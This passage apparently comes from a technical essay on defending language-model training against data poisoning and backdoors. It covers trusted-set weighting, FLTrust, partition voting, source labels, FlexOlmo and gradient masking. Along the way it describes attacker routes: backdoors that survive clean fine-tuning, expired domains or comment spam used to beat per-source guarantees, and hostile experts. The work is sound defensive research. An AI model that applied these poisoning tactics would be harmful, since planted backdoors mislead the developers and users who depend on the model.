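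The weaknesses would also matter less. A model that sorts medical reports doesn't need to know how people talk about football. Comma's dataset also roughly matched FineWeb on science and general knowledge in the small-scale test (38.0% each on one set of science questions, and 29.5% against 29.1% on a broad exam).

Narrow models usually aren't trained from scratch. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model that its author fine-tuned to draw conclusions from the evidence in research articles. A strict licence rule kept 1,431 of the 2,657 training articles and excluded the other 46%, even in a field with many open-access papers. The rule applied to the fine-tuning data but not to the data the underlying model's developer had trained it on. A hospital that wanted a trusted model would have to ask about the pretraining data too, since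 backdoors introduced in pretraining can survive clean fine-tuning.

The case is much weaker for a general assistant. The 2-trillion-token Comma model scored 49.8% on the broad exam, against 77.0% for Qwen3 8B. Kandpal and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair comparison of datasets, because Qwen3 had 18 times the training budget. But a developer limited to openly licensed text could match that budget only by making dozens of passes over the text or adding a great deal of synthetic text. Such a model would also be weaker on everyday life, recent events and most languages other than English, which people expect a general assistant to handle.

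## Using a small trusted set to judge the rest

A developer who wants to keep training on web data can use a trusted set, a small body of verified data, to decide how much weight to give the rest. People can check a few hundred examples by hand, but not 9.7 billion documents. Researchers have developed several such methods, mostly for statistics, image classification and models trained across many phones, but few carry over easily to language models.

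### A short list with one good answer

Suppose half of a dataset is honest and the other half is a copy that an attacker has shifted. Both halves look equally plausible, so no algorithm can tell which is real. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) showed that an algorithm can still learn something useful if it may return several answers and only one has to be close to the truth, an approach called list-decodable learning.

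For example, suppose 1,000 people report what they paid for the same model of used car. Only 400 are honest, and their reports cluster around $9,000. Attackers file 300 reports near $14,000 and 300 near $20,000. The average is $13,800, far from the honest price, but an algorithm that looks for clusters can return three candidates, one of which is $9,000. A few verified sales are then enough to identify the right one. If the attackers instead report prices near $9,500 to blend in, they move the average by only $300.

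For estimating an average, the number of candidates is at most proportional to 1/α, where α is the honest share of the data. If the honest points have a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction, the best candidate satisfies

distance from the true average ≤ constant × σ × √(ln(2/α) / α)

If 10% of the data is honest, the algorithm returns, ignoring constants, about ten candidates, one of them within 5.5σ of the true average. This distance doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, the best candidate is much closer to the true average than a typical honest point, which is about 100σ away. If at least 51% of the data is honest, the algorithm needs to return only one answer.

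The algorithm first gives each data point its own estimate of the answer, then forces all the estimates to stay within a small region. Bad points can affect the estimates for good points only by stretching that region, and the algorithm removes points that stretch it a lot as outliers.

Charikar and colleagues use the term semi-verified learning for the setting where a few data points have been verified. The number of verified points needed to pick among m candidates is proportional to ln m, so a hundred candidates need only twice as many as ten. The verified points must come from the same distribution as the honest data.

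These guarantees require a convex loss, meaning one with a single valley, and a neural network's loss is not convex. The guarantees can be uninformative even for simple models. Charikar and colleagues call their own bound for a linear classifier "essentially vacuous", since a classifier that ignores its input already meets it.

Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, showed that a longer list can bring the best candidate as close to the truth as the user likes, at least for the average of normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1. For an error of ε, the length L of the list and the number of trusted points needed are roughly

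L = exp(ln²(1/α) / ε²), trusted points = ln L / ε²

With 25% honest data, ε = 0.5, and the unknown constants set to 1, this gives a list of about 2,200 candidates and requires 31 trusted points. The number of trusted points again doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the computation grows roughly as the dimension to the power ln L. For 1,000 dimensions that would be about 10^23 steps, and a language model has billions of weights.

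### Learning how the labels go wrong

A more practical use of trusted data is to estimate the errors in the untrusted data and correct for them. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) does this for classifiers whose training labels are unreliable. Its method, Gold Loss Correction, estimates a corruption matrix C, where entry C_ij is the probability that an example of true class i has the label j.

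The method has three steps:

1. Train a model on the untrusted data, so that it learns to predict the labels as they are, mistakes included.
2. Run that model on the trusted examples. For each true class i, average the probabilities it gives to each label. These averages are row i of the matrix.
3. Train a new model on both datasets. For trusted examples, use the ordinary loss. For an untrusted example with label j, use

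loss = −ln(C_1j × p_1 + C_2j × p_2 + …)

where p_i is the new model's probability that the true class is i. The sum is the chance of seeing the label j if the new model is right about the example.

Suppose the trusted set for a spam filter shows that people label 40% of spam as legitimate and 10% of legitimate mail as spam. The new model gives a message a 90% probability of being spam, but its label is "legitimate". The ordinary loss would be −ln 0.10 = 2.3, which would push the model strongly toward the label. The corrected loss is only −ln(0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9) = −ln 0.45 = 0.8, because people often label spam as legitimate.

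The table shows some results when 5% of the data is trusted and the corruption consists of attacker-style flips, which give examples of one class the label of a single other class. The figures are roughly the average error rate over eleven levels of corruption, from no flipped labels to all of them.

| Task | Untrusted data, no correction | Trusted data only | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
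| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) | 53.3 | 39.6 | 6.6 |
| IMDB (positive or negative film reviews) | 49.2 | 36.9 | 25.2 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 56.2 | 35.9 | 15.8 |

The corrected model beat both alternatives, so the untrusted data was worth keeping even though much of it was wrong. Trusted examples helped most when the errors were systematic. When labels on CIFAR-10 were scrambled at random, an older correction that uses no trusted data did as well (average error of 9.1 against 9.0), but with systematic label flips its average error was 38.6. This favours the defender, since deliberate errors tend to be systematic.

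However, the method assumes that an example's chance of getting a wrong label depends only on its class. A backdoor breaks this assumption, because the attacker mislabels only examples that contain the trigger. The trusted examples don't contain it, so the first model would classify them correctly. The matrix would then show almost no corruption, and the correction would have almost no effect.

The method also fits classification much better than text generation. In pretraining, the "label" is the next token, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the matrix would have 2.5 billion entries. Even a complete matrix would not help against a planted claim that one brand is better than another, because each word in the claim is normal.

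### Weighting each contributor's update

Another approach judges data by its effect on the model, without inspecting the data itself. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) does this for federated learning, in which phones or companies train copies of a shared model on their own data and send back only the changes to its weights. The company running the service can't see the data, and some contributors may be hostile.

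In each round, the company also trains a copy on its own trusted set, which gives it a trusted update g₀. It compares each contributor's update gᵢ with g₀ and calculates

trust score = max(0, cosine similarity of gᵢ and g₀)

rescaled update = gᵢ × (length of g₀ ÷ length of gᵢ)

new update = sum of (trust score × rescaled update) ÷ sum of trust scores

The cosine similarity of two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions. Suppose a model has two weights, the trusted update is (5, 0), and three contributors send updates.

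| Contributor | Update sent | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest A | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (4, 3) |
| Honest B | (6, −8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (3, −4) |
| Hostile C | (−60, 80) | −0.6 | 0 | (−3, 4) |

A plain average would be (−16.7, 25), almost entirely C's work. FLTrust gives

(0.8 × (4, 3) + 0.6 × (3, −4)) ÷ 1.4 = (3.6, 0)

C has no effect. The rescaling matters as much as the trust score, because without it an update that points roughly the right way could still dominate through its size.

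Suppose C instead sends (30, 40), which partly agrees with the trusted update. Its score is now 0.6, its rescaled update is (3, 4), and the new combined update is (3.4, 1.2). C has moved the second weight, on which the trusted set gives no information. The formula limits how far one contributor can do this. Before the division by the total trust, the part of its contribution perpendicular to g₀ has a length equal to the length of g₀ times the cosine and the sine of the angle between the two updates, which is at most half the length of g₀. But several hostile contributors can push in the same direction, and a clean trusted set would be unlikely to cover a change like a backdoor.

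Cao and colleagues tested the method on five image datasets and one of phone sensor readings, with trusted sets of fewer than 100 examples. When 40% to 60% of contributors were hostile and adapted their attack to the defence, the models were as accurate as models trained by plain averaging with no attack. On one version of a handwritten digit dataset, the error rate stayed at 4% with 60% of contributors hostile. An older defence that only looks for outliers went from 10% error to 90% under an attack designed for it.

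A company can often get a small trusted set. Google, for example, had employees type on its phone keyboard to create trusted data for predicting the next word. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) points out that a provider who trained the first version of an image model on clean data can keep some of that data as the trusted set, in this case 1,000 images.

Cao and colleagues also proved that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one, no matter how many contributors are hostile. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and trusted data from the same distribution as everyone else's. The bound contains the factor √(d / size of the trusted set), where d is the number of weights. That factor is about 84 times larger for seven billion weights than for a million, so the bound guarantees very little for a language model.

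The trusted set also determines what counts as normal. FLTrust works as long as that set doesn't differ too much from the overall training data. If a developer used it to weight websites, and the trusted set were English reference text, honest pages in Swahili or about beekeeping might well produce updates that point in other directions and so lose influence. The model could then learn much less from those pages, even though they would still be in the training data.

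### Voting without a trusted set

A developer without a trusted set can instead limit the influence of each example. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, use a hash function to split the training data into k parts, so that each example's part depends only on its content. They train a separate model on each part and combine the models' predictions by vote. A poisoned example that an attacker adds can therefore affect only one model.

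Suppose that 250 models vote on whether a picture shows a cat, and 150 say cat, 60 say dog and 40 say something else. Changing one vote from cat to dog narrows the gap by two, so the number of added examples that can't change the result is

(150 − 60) ÷ 2 = 45

An attacker needs at least 46 poisoned examples, or 45 if a tie counts as dog. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the altered version may join a different part, so the guarantee covers only 22 altered examples. It holds whatever the poisoned examples contain, because it is calculated as if a single one could completely control a model's vote.

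The drawback is that each model trains on only a small part of the data. The table shows this for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

| Models | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one model | Changes tolerated, median test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | 23.2% | none |

The highest possible guarantee is half the number of models, so adding models raises it. But the models also became weaker and agreed less often, so the typical guarantee fell. The results were far better when the attacker could change only the labels. In that case, Levine and Feizi let every model learn from all the images without labels and split only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89% accurate, and the vote on the median image could withstand 392 changed labels.

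The same idea would let a developer use a trusted corpus in a vote. Every model could train on the whole corpus, plus its own share of the untrusted data. The guarantee would still hold, because an attacker can't change the trusted corpus.

### One vote per source

Outsiders who can write to a website usually control many documents on it, so a limit of 45 examples isn't much protection. The bound improves if the hash uses the name of the source instead of the document's content, which sends everything from one website to the same model:

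hostile sources tolerated = (150 − 60) ÷ 2 = 45, however many documents each one supplies

Changing an existing source now counts only once, because its name stays the same and its documents stay with the same model.

If an attacker puts 250 poisoned documents on one site and the developer assigns documents to the 250 models individually, the poisoned documents will reach about 158 models, far more than the guarantee covers. Assigning whole sites would confine them to one model, which the guarantee does cover. Individual assignment might also stop this attack in practice, though without a guarantee, because each model would get only one or two of the documents, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few to install their backdoor.

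That guarantee depends on how the developer defines a source. If each domain counts as a source, someone who buys 46 expired domains controls 46 sources. Someone who posts comments on thousands of other people's sites can reach every model, unless the developer separates the comments from the pages and treats all the comments as one source. The parts would also be very uneven. For example, only one model would learn from Wikipedia, unless the developer had checked the snapshot well enough to share it with all of them.

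Splitting the data would hurt pretraining even more than it hurt image classification. Divided among 250 models, the 5.93 trillion tokens used to train the smaller Olmo 3 model come to about 24 billion each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for models with 1.2 billion parameters, and the developer would have to run all 250 to generate each word of an answer. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is right, no defence can beat this kind of voting by more than a constant factor, provided the models learn from data as efficiently as possible. Defences may still be able to improve within that factor. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) found that measuring each model's robustness, instead of assuming that one bad label controls it, gives stronger guarantees with the data split into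 far fewer parts. Its exact method covers only changed labels and very wide networks.

### Certificates for language models

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts the vote to language models. Text is harder than pictures because a change to one token affects every token after it. The models therefore vote on each token in turn, and the whole passage gets the weakest guarantee of any of its tokens.

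They also distinguish keeping an answer unchanged from preventing one particular harmful answer, which is often easier. In the 150 to 60 vote, an attacker could make "dog" win with about 45 examples but would need about 75 to produce an answer that none of the models had given.

In the largest test, 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model were each fine-tuned on 100 of 50,000 examples to choose the right software tool for a request, and the copies voted on the answer. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to change the tool chosen. The vote was right 67% of the time, against 40% for the model without fine-tuning. On a single graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Spreading the work over many processors removes the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation.

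The guarantees were much weaker for preference training, where Ghitu and Wicker used 20 models. With one poisoned example, a plain vote could guarantee only about the first six tokens of a reply, and with nine, it could guarantee less than one token. The vote did better against a real attack than it was guaranteed to. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model and at most 5.7% against the vote.

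All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, which helps explain why they agreed so often. But if that model had a backdoor from its pretraining data, all 500 would probably have it too and would vote for the same wrong answer. The certificate doesn't rule this out because it covers only the fine-tuning data.

### When the trusted set isn't clean

Voting doesn't need a trusted set, but the other methods do, as do many ways of finding or removing backdoors. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still describes defences applied after training as relying on a small clean set. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested five such defences with a few poisoned examples in that set.

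| Defence | Measure | With a clean set | Bad examples added | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, which looks for poisoned images | Poisoned images caught (guessing: 50%) | 99.95% | 1 in 100 | 3.11% |
| MNTD, which looks for poisoned models | Detection score (guessing: 50) | 99.92 | 10 in 1,000 | 62.78 |
| Neural Cleanse, which removes backdoors | Attack success rate (no defence: 97.4%) | 18.83% | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67% |
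| I-BAU, which removes backdoors | Attack success rate (no defence: 97.4%) | 12.58% | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82% |
| MW-Net, which reweights training examples | Accuracy (no defence: 69.99%) | 91.18% | 20 in 100 | 81.84% |

A single bad image made the detector far worse than guessing. MW-Net, the most similar to the methods above, was much more robust and was still useful when a fifth of its trusted labels were wrong.

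Zeng and colleagues didn't test Gold Loss Correction or FLTrust. Gold Loss Correction should get worse gradually as bad examples enter the trusted set, because one bad example among n trusted examples of a class can change an entry in the corruption matrix by at most 1/n. FLTrust could be more fragile, since one example with a large error might turn the trusted update in the wrong direction, and the company would then give more weight to contributors whose updates pointed the same way.

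Checking by hand doesn't guarantee a clean set either. Zeng and colleagues had 48 people from three data-labelling companies inspect sets of 1,000 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned images when the attacker had changed only the labels, 11% when the attacker had changed both label and image, and more than 86% when the attacker had subtly altered the image and left the label correct. They also rejected 9% of the clean images. At those rates, if the attacker had changed both label and image, about 1.3% of the approved images would be poisoned, more than the 1% that ruined the detector.

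Their own remedy, Meta-Sift, builds a clean set automatically. It looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other, since a model trained on clean data should do badly on poisoned data. It then keeps the examples most likely to belong to the clean part. In tests on four image datasets, it picked sets with no poisoned examples under a wide range of attacks. But it depends on the poison looking different from the clean data, and attackers who know about the method will try to make the two look alike.

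How the developer chooses the trusted set matters more than its size. If one document in a million is poisoned, 100 documents picked at random have a 0.01% chance of including a bad one. A set that an outsider can predict is much riskier. Wikipedia is an obvious choice for a trusted set, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that about one bad edit in fifteen could get into a snapshot.

### What researchers have tried on language models

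Recent work on language models mostly uses trusted or known examples to search for bad ones. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output, usually by comparing gradients. *DATE-LM* (2025) is a benchmark for these methods. In one test, fewer than 100 unsafe examples are hidden among 10,000 ordinary conversations, and a method has to find them using 10 to 30 reference examples of unsafe behaviour. Detection was worse with model-written references than with verified ones.

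In one of the best results, the method in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) picked out 250 harmful examples from a fine-tuning set of 5,000 with nearly perfect precision. But it starts from a prompt that already makes the model misbehave, which the developer doesn't have when the backdoor is hidden.

*GradSentry* (2026) doesn't need a trusted set, because it looks for unusual patterns in the gradients of the fine-tuning examples. In tests on datasets with no poison, it wrongly flagged about 11% of the examples in the hardest dataset. That is tolerable for a few thousand examples, since someone can recheck the flagged ones. At the same rate, filtering Olmo 3's 9.7 billion web documents would discard about a billion harmless ones.

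A defender can also add trusted data directly to the training mix, without using it to judge the rest. Draganov and colleagues found that this weakened their attack, but only when the defender had enough clean data they could trust. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, clean data made the poison work better, so whether adding it helps depends on the attack.

None of this work covers pretraining on the web. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026), contributors train small add-on modules while the pretrained model stays frozen. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends one form of data cleaning for fine-tuning sets and high-risk subsets rather than whole pretraining corpora. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) notes that attribution methods require too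 much computation to be used on larger models.

The smaller Olmo 3 model trains on 512 chunks of text at each step, and the software needs only their average gradient. Scoring every chunk with an FLTrust-style method would take 512 separate gradients of seven billion numbers each, or 3.6 trillion numbers per step. A developer could process them one at a time to save memory, but training would be slower. A chunk can also contain several documents, so scoring each source would require keeping sources separate until the training step.

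User feedback is a more promising place to start. It is much smaller than a pretraining corpus, it divides naturally into contributors by account, and developers already have in-house conversations that could serve as a trusted set. The developer could compute one update per account and weight it as FLTrust does. The trust score would probably do little against the 100 or 200 votes about an invented animal in Hillel and colleagues' test, because no in-house conversation mentions the animal. The rescaling would help more, because it gives an account with 200 votes no more influence than one with five.

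## Source labels and separate modules inside the model

Shuffling the training data erases each document's origin unless the developer carries that information into training. The developer can add a source label to each document, which the model reads along with the text, or reserve certain weights for certain sources and switch those weights off later. Researchers developed most of these methods for other purposes, such as reducing training costs, handling copyright, or removing dangerous knowledge, so their value against an attacker has to be assessed separately.

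### An address in front of every document

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a labelling method called MeCo (metadata conditioning then cooldown). For the first 90% of pretraining, each document comes after its site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org before an article on Bill Gates. The loss covers only the document's own tokens, so the model learns to use the address but not to predict it. For the last 10%, the documents appear without addresses, because users don't type one before a question. Without this last phase, the model averaged 50.3 on ten tests that didn't include addresses, while an ordinary model averaged 55.7.

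An ordinary model learns the probability of the next token given the text so far. A model trained with source labels learns that probability given both the text and its source. Gao and colleagues give the example of Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, who appears in memes, interviews and financial reports. A labelled model can learn how each kind of site writes about him instead of learning a blend. A defender might hope that labels would similarly lead the model to associate a planted claim with one website rather than treat it as generally true.

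After 160 billion tokens, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with MeCo averaged 56.7. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match it, so MeCo used a third less data. The difference at equal data is only one point, from single runs, but MeCo also helped with models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with three different web corpora.

The labels seem to help by grouping related documents, not through anything the model can read in a site's name. When the team replaced each address with a random string, always the same one for the same site, the average was again 56.7. Keeping only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave 56.2. Short topic descriptions written by another model gave 56.6, though producing them took about as much computing as pretraining the model.

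This is convenient for a defender, who could invent their own labels, such as one for each level of checking. But the "org" labels gave only about half the gain, and a label with only two levels of trust would be even coarser.

The team also put web addresses in front of test questions. The MeCo model scored 60.9% on a common-sense test with the address of the trivia site factmonster.com, 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of the forum 4chan. Even invented addresses helped. A developer could use this to steer a model towards its better sources, but anyone else who can put text in the prompt could steer it too. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) warns that even reliable metadata can silently control a model's behaviour.

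### Useful text among junk

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, offer a possible explanation of why labels help. They trained models on biographies of invented people, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained and could measure how much of it each model stored. When each fact appeared 100 times in training, models stored about one bit per weight.

They then diluted the data with junk. One-eighth of the tokens came from the useful biographies, with each fact appearing 100 times, and seven-eighths came from junk biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, but only by a factor of 2 when a special token preceded every useful biography. A model with 100 million weights could store roughly two million useful biographies without junk,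 100,000 with junk, and one million with junk and the token.

The models learned from the data alone that the text after the token was worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore recommend adding domain names to all pretraining data, expecting models to learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge.

The junk in this experiment was random, but an attacker's text wouldn't be. The model benefited from storing the marked biographies because their facts recurred, and storing claims that a propaganda network repeats on thousands of pages would bring the same benefit. The experiment also contained no false statements about the people in those biographies, so it can't show whether a label helps a model choose between a true claim and a planted one.

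### When labels hurt

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that labels can also make a model worse. They generated sentences from 32 related artificial grammars, each defined by five two-way choices, and labelled half of the training sentences with some or all of their grammar's choices. They then had the trained models continue unlabelled sentences and measured how often the results were grammatical.

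| Choices revealed by the label | Opening of 5 tokens | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With a short opening, the models that had trained on detailed labels failed almost completely. With longer openings they caught up, and some did better than the model without labels. To continue an unlabelled sentence, a model implicitly calculates

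P(continuation | opening) = sum over labels of P(label | opening) × P(continuation | opening, label)

Labelled training makes the last term easier to learn but gives the model less practice at the term before it, which is working out the label from the text. Only a long opening contains enough clues to make up for that. The average prediction loss was the same with and without labels, so a developer who watched only the loss would miss the problem.

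Many questions to a chatbot are short and carry no label. The result is also a concern for security, because a model that depends on labels may be worse at recognising a source's text when the label is missing or wrong. However, the grammars are far simpler than real text, and the MeCo models, which had a final training phase without labels, did better than ordinary models on most tests.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, measured how firmly labels tie facts to their sources, using news articles labelled by web address, country and continent. They asked questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency releases the census figures. A model passed a pair only if it leaned towards the right answer for both countries. With labels in both the training data and the question, a 3-billion-parameter model passed on 24.1% of the pairs, compared with 21.4% for a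 model trained without labels but given them in the question. At 1 billion parameters, the figures were 7.8% and 6.0%.

Training on labels added less than three points, and even the better model failed to keep two countries' facts apart in three-quarters of cases. The gain grew with model size and might be much larger in a commercial model. But on this evidence, a developer shouldn't count on a model to keep associating a planted claim with the website it came from.

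### Models that ignore the label they are given

Ordinary models pretrain on text without source labels, and as a result they weigh sources poorly. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, each with a web address and written in the style of that site. The prompt warned the models to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often three of the models used information from fan fiction anyway.

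| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the fan fiction answers the question, so the model should decline | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| The fan fiction contradicts an encyclopedia | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Write a factual summary from both | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

The models could generally distinguish the better source. When an encyclopedia contradicted the story, the two reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, nearly always chose the encyclopedia, but when the story was the only source, they repeated it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its reasoning that fan fiction isn't a factual source but still included a grant programme from the story in its summary.

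These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may well do better. The test also covers text in the prompt, not training data. Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect the cause lies in pretraining, where models process text without source labels and can tell sources apart mainly by style. They suggest adding labels during pretraining. That is plausible, but the models in this test didn't fail because they lacked source information, since the prompt included the address.

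### Who can get a trusted label

None of the labelling experiments included deliberately poisoned data, so the case for labels as a defence depends on reasoning about how an attacker would respond.

Because the pipeline attaches the label, an outsider can't simply declare a page to be Wikipedia. But MeCo's labels are ordinary text, so an outsider could type something that looks like one into the page. A developer can prevent this by using a reserved token that the software never produces from a document's own text.

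A bigger problem is that the label identifies the web address, not the writer. A reader's comment would carry the newspaper's label, a vandal's edit would carry Wikipedia's, and the buyer of an expired domain would inherit the old site's. Labels preserve the result of a check when the data is shuffled, but someone still has to do the check. If nobody has separated comments from articles, the newspaper's label makes the model more likely to believe the comments.

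MeCo's final phase creates another opening for planted claims, because the model reads that text without labels that would link a claim to its source. The phase may also weaken links the model learned earlier, since its purpose is to make the model's knowledge available without an address. In addition, text seen late in training can have an outsized effect, as Tice and colleagues found for documents about AI. It would therefore make sense to use only text from trusted sources in this phase. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, a phase lasting 10% of pretraining would take 593 billion tokens, a little more than one pass through the filtered Common Pile, which would need checking before it counted as trusted.

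Source labels are at least easy to add, since web crawls already record the addresses and labelling takes almost no computation. There is some evidence that labels can also signal reliability. Higuchi and colleagues cite earlier research in which tagging sources by reliability helped models prioritise better information during fine-tuning. A sensible next experiment would be to plant the same false claim under a trusted and an untrusted label and compare the results.

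### One module for each data owner

With source labels alone, everything the model learns is still stored in the same weights. FlexOlmo, a design from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), stores each source's contribution in separate weights. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses a few of several parallel modules ("experts") to process each token.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, describe the training in three steps:

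1. Ai2 trains an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public text.
2. Each data owner copies that model's expert modules and trains the copy on their own data, here 50 billion tokens, while the original experts and all the shared layers stay frozen. The owner also trains a short vector that tells the router which tokens suit the new expert.
3. Ai2 puts the experts side by side and joins the vectors into one router. Nobody has to pool any data.

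To remove a source, the developer deletes its expert and its vector. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert for news, the model got worse at writing news articles, but its performance on other tasks hardly changed.

This method gives a defender the cleanest separation of any covered here. Because the shared weights stay frozen, a poisoned expert can't alter them or the other experts, and the developer can delete it in moments without retraining. The guarantee is slightly weaker if the developer retrains the router after combining the experts, because this adjusts all the vectors together. This optional step uses public text selected to resemble each owner's data. Skipping it lowers average accuracy by about one point (from 47.8 to 46.7).

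FlexOlmo is somewhat less accurate overall than a similar model trained on all the data together. In a test with four experts, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while the joint model averaged 51.5 with twice the training computation. The public model alone averaged 36.9. A joint model with the same training computation as FlexOlmo was trained on half as much data and scored 46.3. FlexOlmo also takes more computation to run. A later version with three active experts beat Ai2's OLMo 2 model by three points after equal training computation, but needed 2.5 times as much computation to answer.

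Shi and colleagues designed FlexOlmo for owners who can't share their data, and their main experiments include no hostile owner. A hostile owner would control both the expert and the vector that attracts tokens to it. The design gives each new expert a slight handicap in the router so that experts don't crowd each other out, but nobody has tested whether that restrains an expert trained to take over when a trigger appears. A backdoor in an expert would work until somebody noticed the problem and deleted the expert. Deleting it requires knowing which expert is bad, but once a trigger was known, testing the model with each expert switched off would narrow the search quickly.

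A more basic problem is that FlexOlmo's public model trains on text from Common Crawl, which puts the least trusted text in the one part nobody can remove. A security-minded developer would want a base trained on trusted sources and a removable expert trained on the open web. The model could then use the web expert for conversation and run without it when an agent issues commands on a user's computer. But nobody has shown that this works. Shi and colleagues trained each expert on 50 billion tokens, on top of a base trained on a trillion, whereas a web expert would need to learn far more than its base had.

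### Masking the gradient

Gradient routing tolerates some sorting mistakes, unlike FlexOlmo, which requires the sources to be sorted perfectly before training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) trains a single model on all the data, but multiplies the gradients from each document by a mask that determines which weights the document may change. A mask value of 1 lets the gradient through, and 0 blocks it. After training, the developer deletes the weights set aside for the unwanted data.

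Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this into selective gradient masking. Their aim was to remove dangerous knowledge, but the same procedure could quarantine untrusted text. The developer sets aside a few weights in every layer and sorts the documents into three groups:

- Documents labelled for quarantine pass through the whole model, but update only the quarantined weights.
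- Documents labelled as safe pass through the model with the quarantined weights set to zero, so they neither use nor change them.
- Unlabelled documents train the model normally and may update everything.

The effect appears in a toy model whose output is s + q, where s is a shared weight and q a quarantined one. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and a target, so the gradient for either weight is output − target. A training step subtracts half the gradient from each weight it updates. Training on trusted text has brought the output to the correct value, 1, with s = 1 and q = 0. Poisoned documents have a target of 5.

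| Document | Output during the step | Gradient | s afterwards | q afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, labelled for quarantine | 1 + 0 = 1 | −4, masked for s | 1 | 2 |
| Poisoned, unlabelled | 1 + 2 = 3 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trusted, with q set to zero | 2 | +1 | 1.5 | 3 |

Deleting q leaves an output of 1.5. Suppose the developer had instead trained a model with only the shared weight s, using a filter that caught the labelled document but missed the other. The missed document would move s from 1 to 3, and the trusted document would bring it back to 2. In this example, masking leaves half as much error as filtering.

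The improvement comes from the second row. The quarantined weight had already learned part of the poison from the labelled document, so the unlabelled one produced a smaller gradient and the shared weight learned less from it. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. In one experiment, they sent only the word "California" to one spot in a language model, and words such as Oregon, Texas and Sacramento ended up there too. A rival method that kept the two kinds of text in completely separate modules didn't have this advantage. Unlabelled unwanted documents trained the other module, so deleting the module for unwanted text removed the knowledge only if every unwanted document had a label. FlexOlmo's strict separation would probably have the same weakness if an owner's data contained text that belonged elsewhere.

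### How much gets into the shared weights

Shilov and colleagues measured leakage by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and trying to confine the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, which came to 144 million tokens. After they deleted the quarantined weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so

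leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144 million ≈ 0.7%

This model's leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. A filter that missed the same text would have a leakage of 100% by definition.

If poison leaked at the same rate, 10,000 poisoned documents that escaped labelling would affect the shared weights about as much as 50 to 200 documents in an ordinary model. That range includes the 100 documents that were too few to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment, so masking could make a hopeless filtering problem borderline.

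But the estimate depends on absorption, which needs labelled examples of the same thing. Spanish is easy to recognise, and most of the Spanish text was labelled. A secret trigger might appear only in unlabelled documents, so the quarantined weights would have learned nothing about it from labelled data. In the toy example, an unlabelled poisoned document that arrived first would have moved both weights by 2, taking s from 1 to 3.

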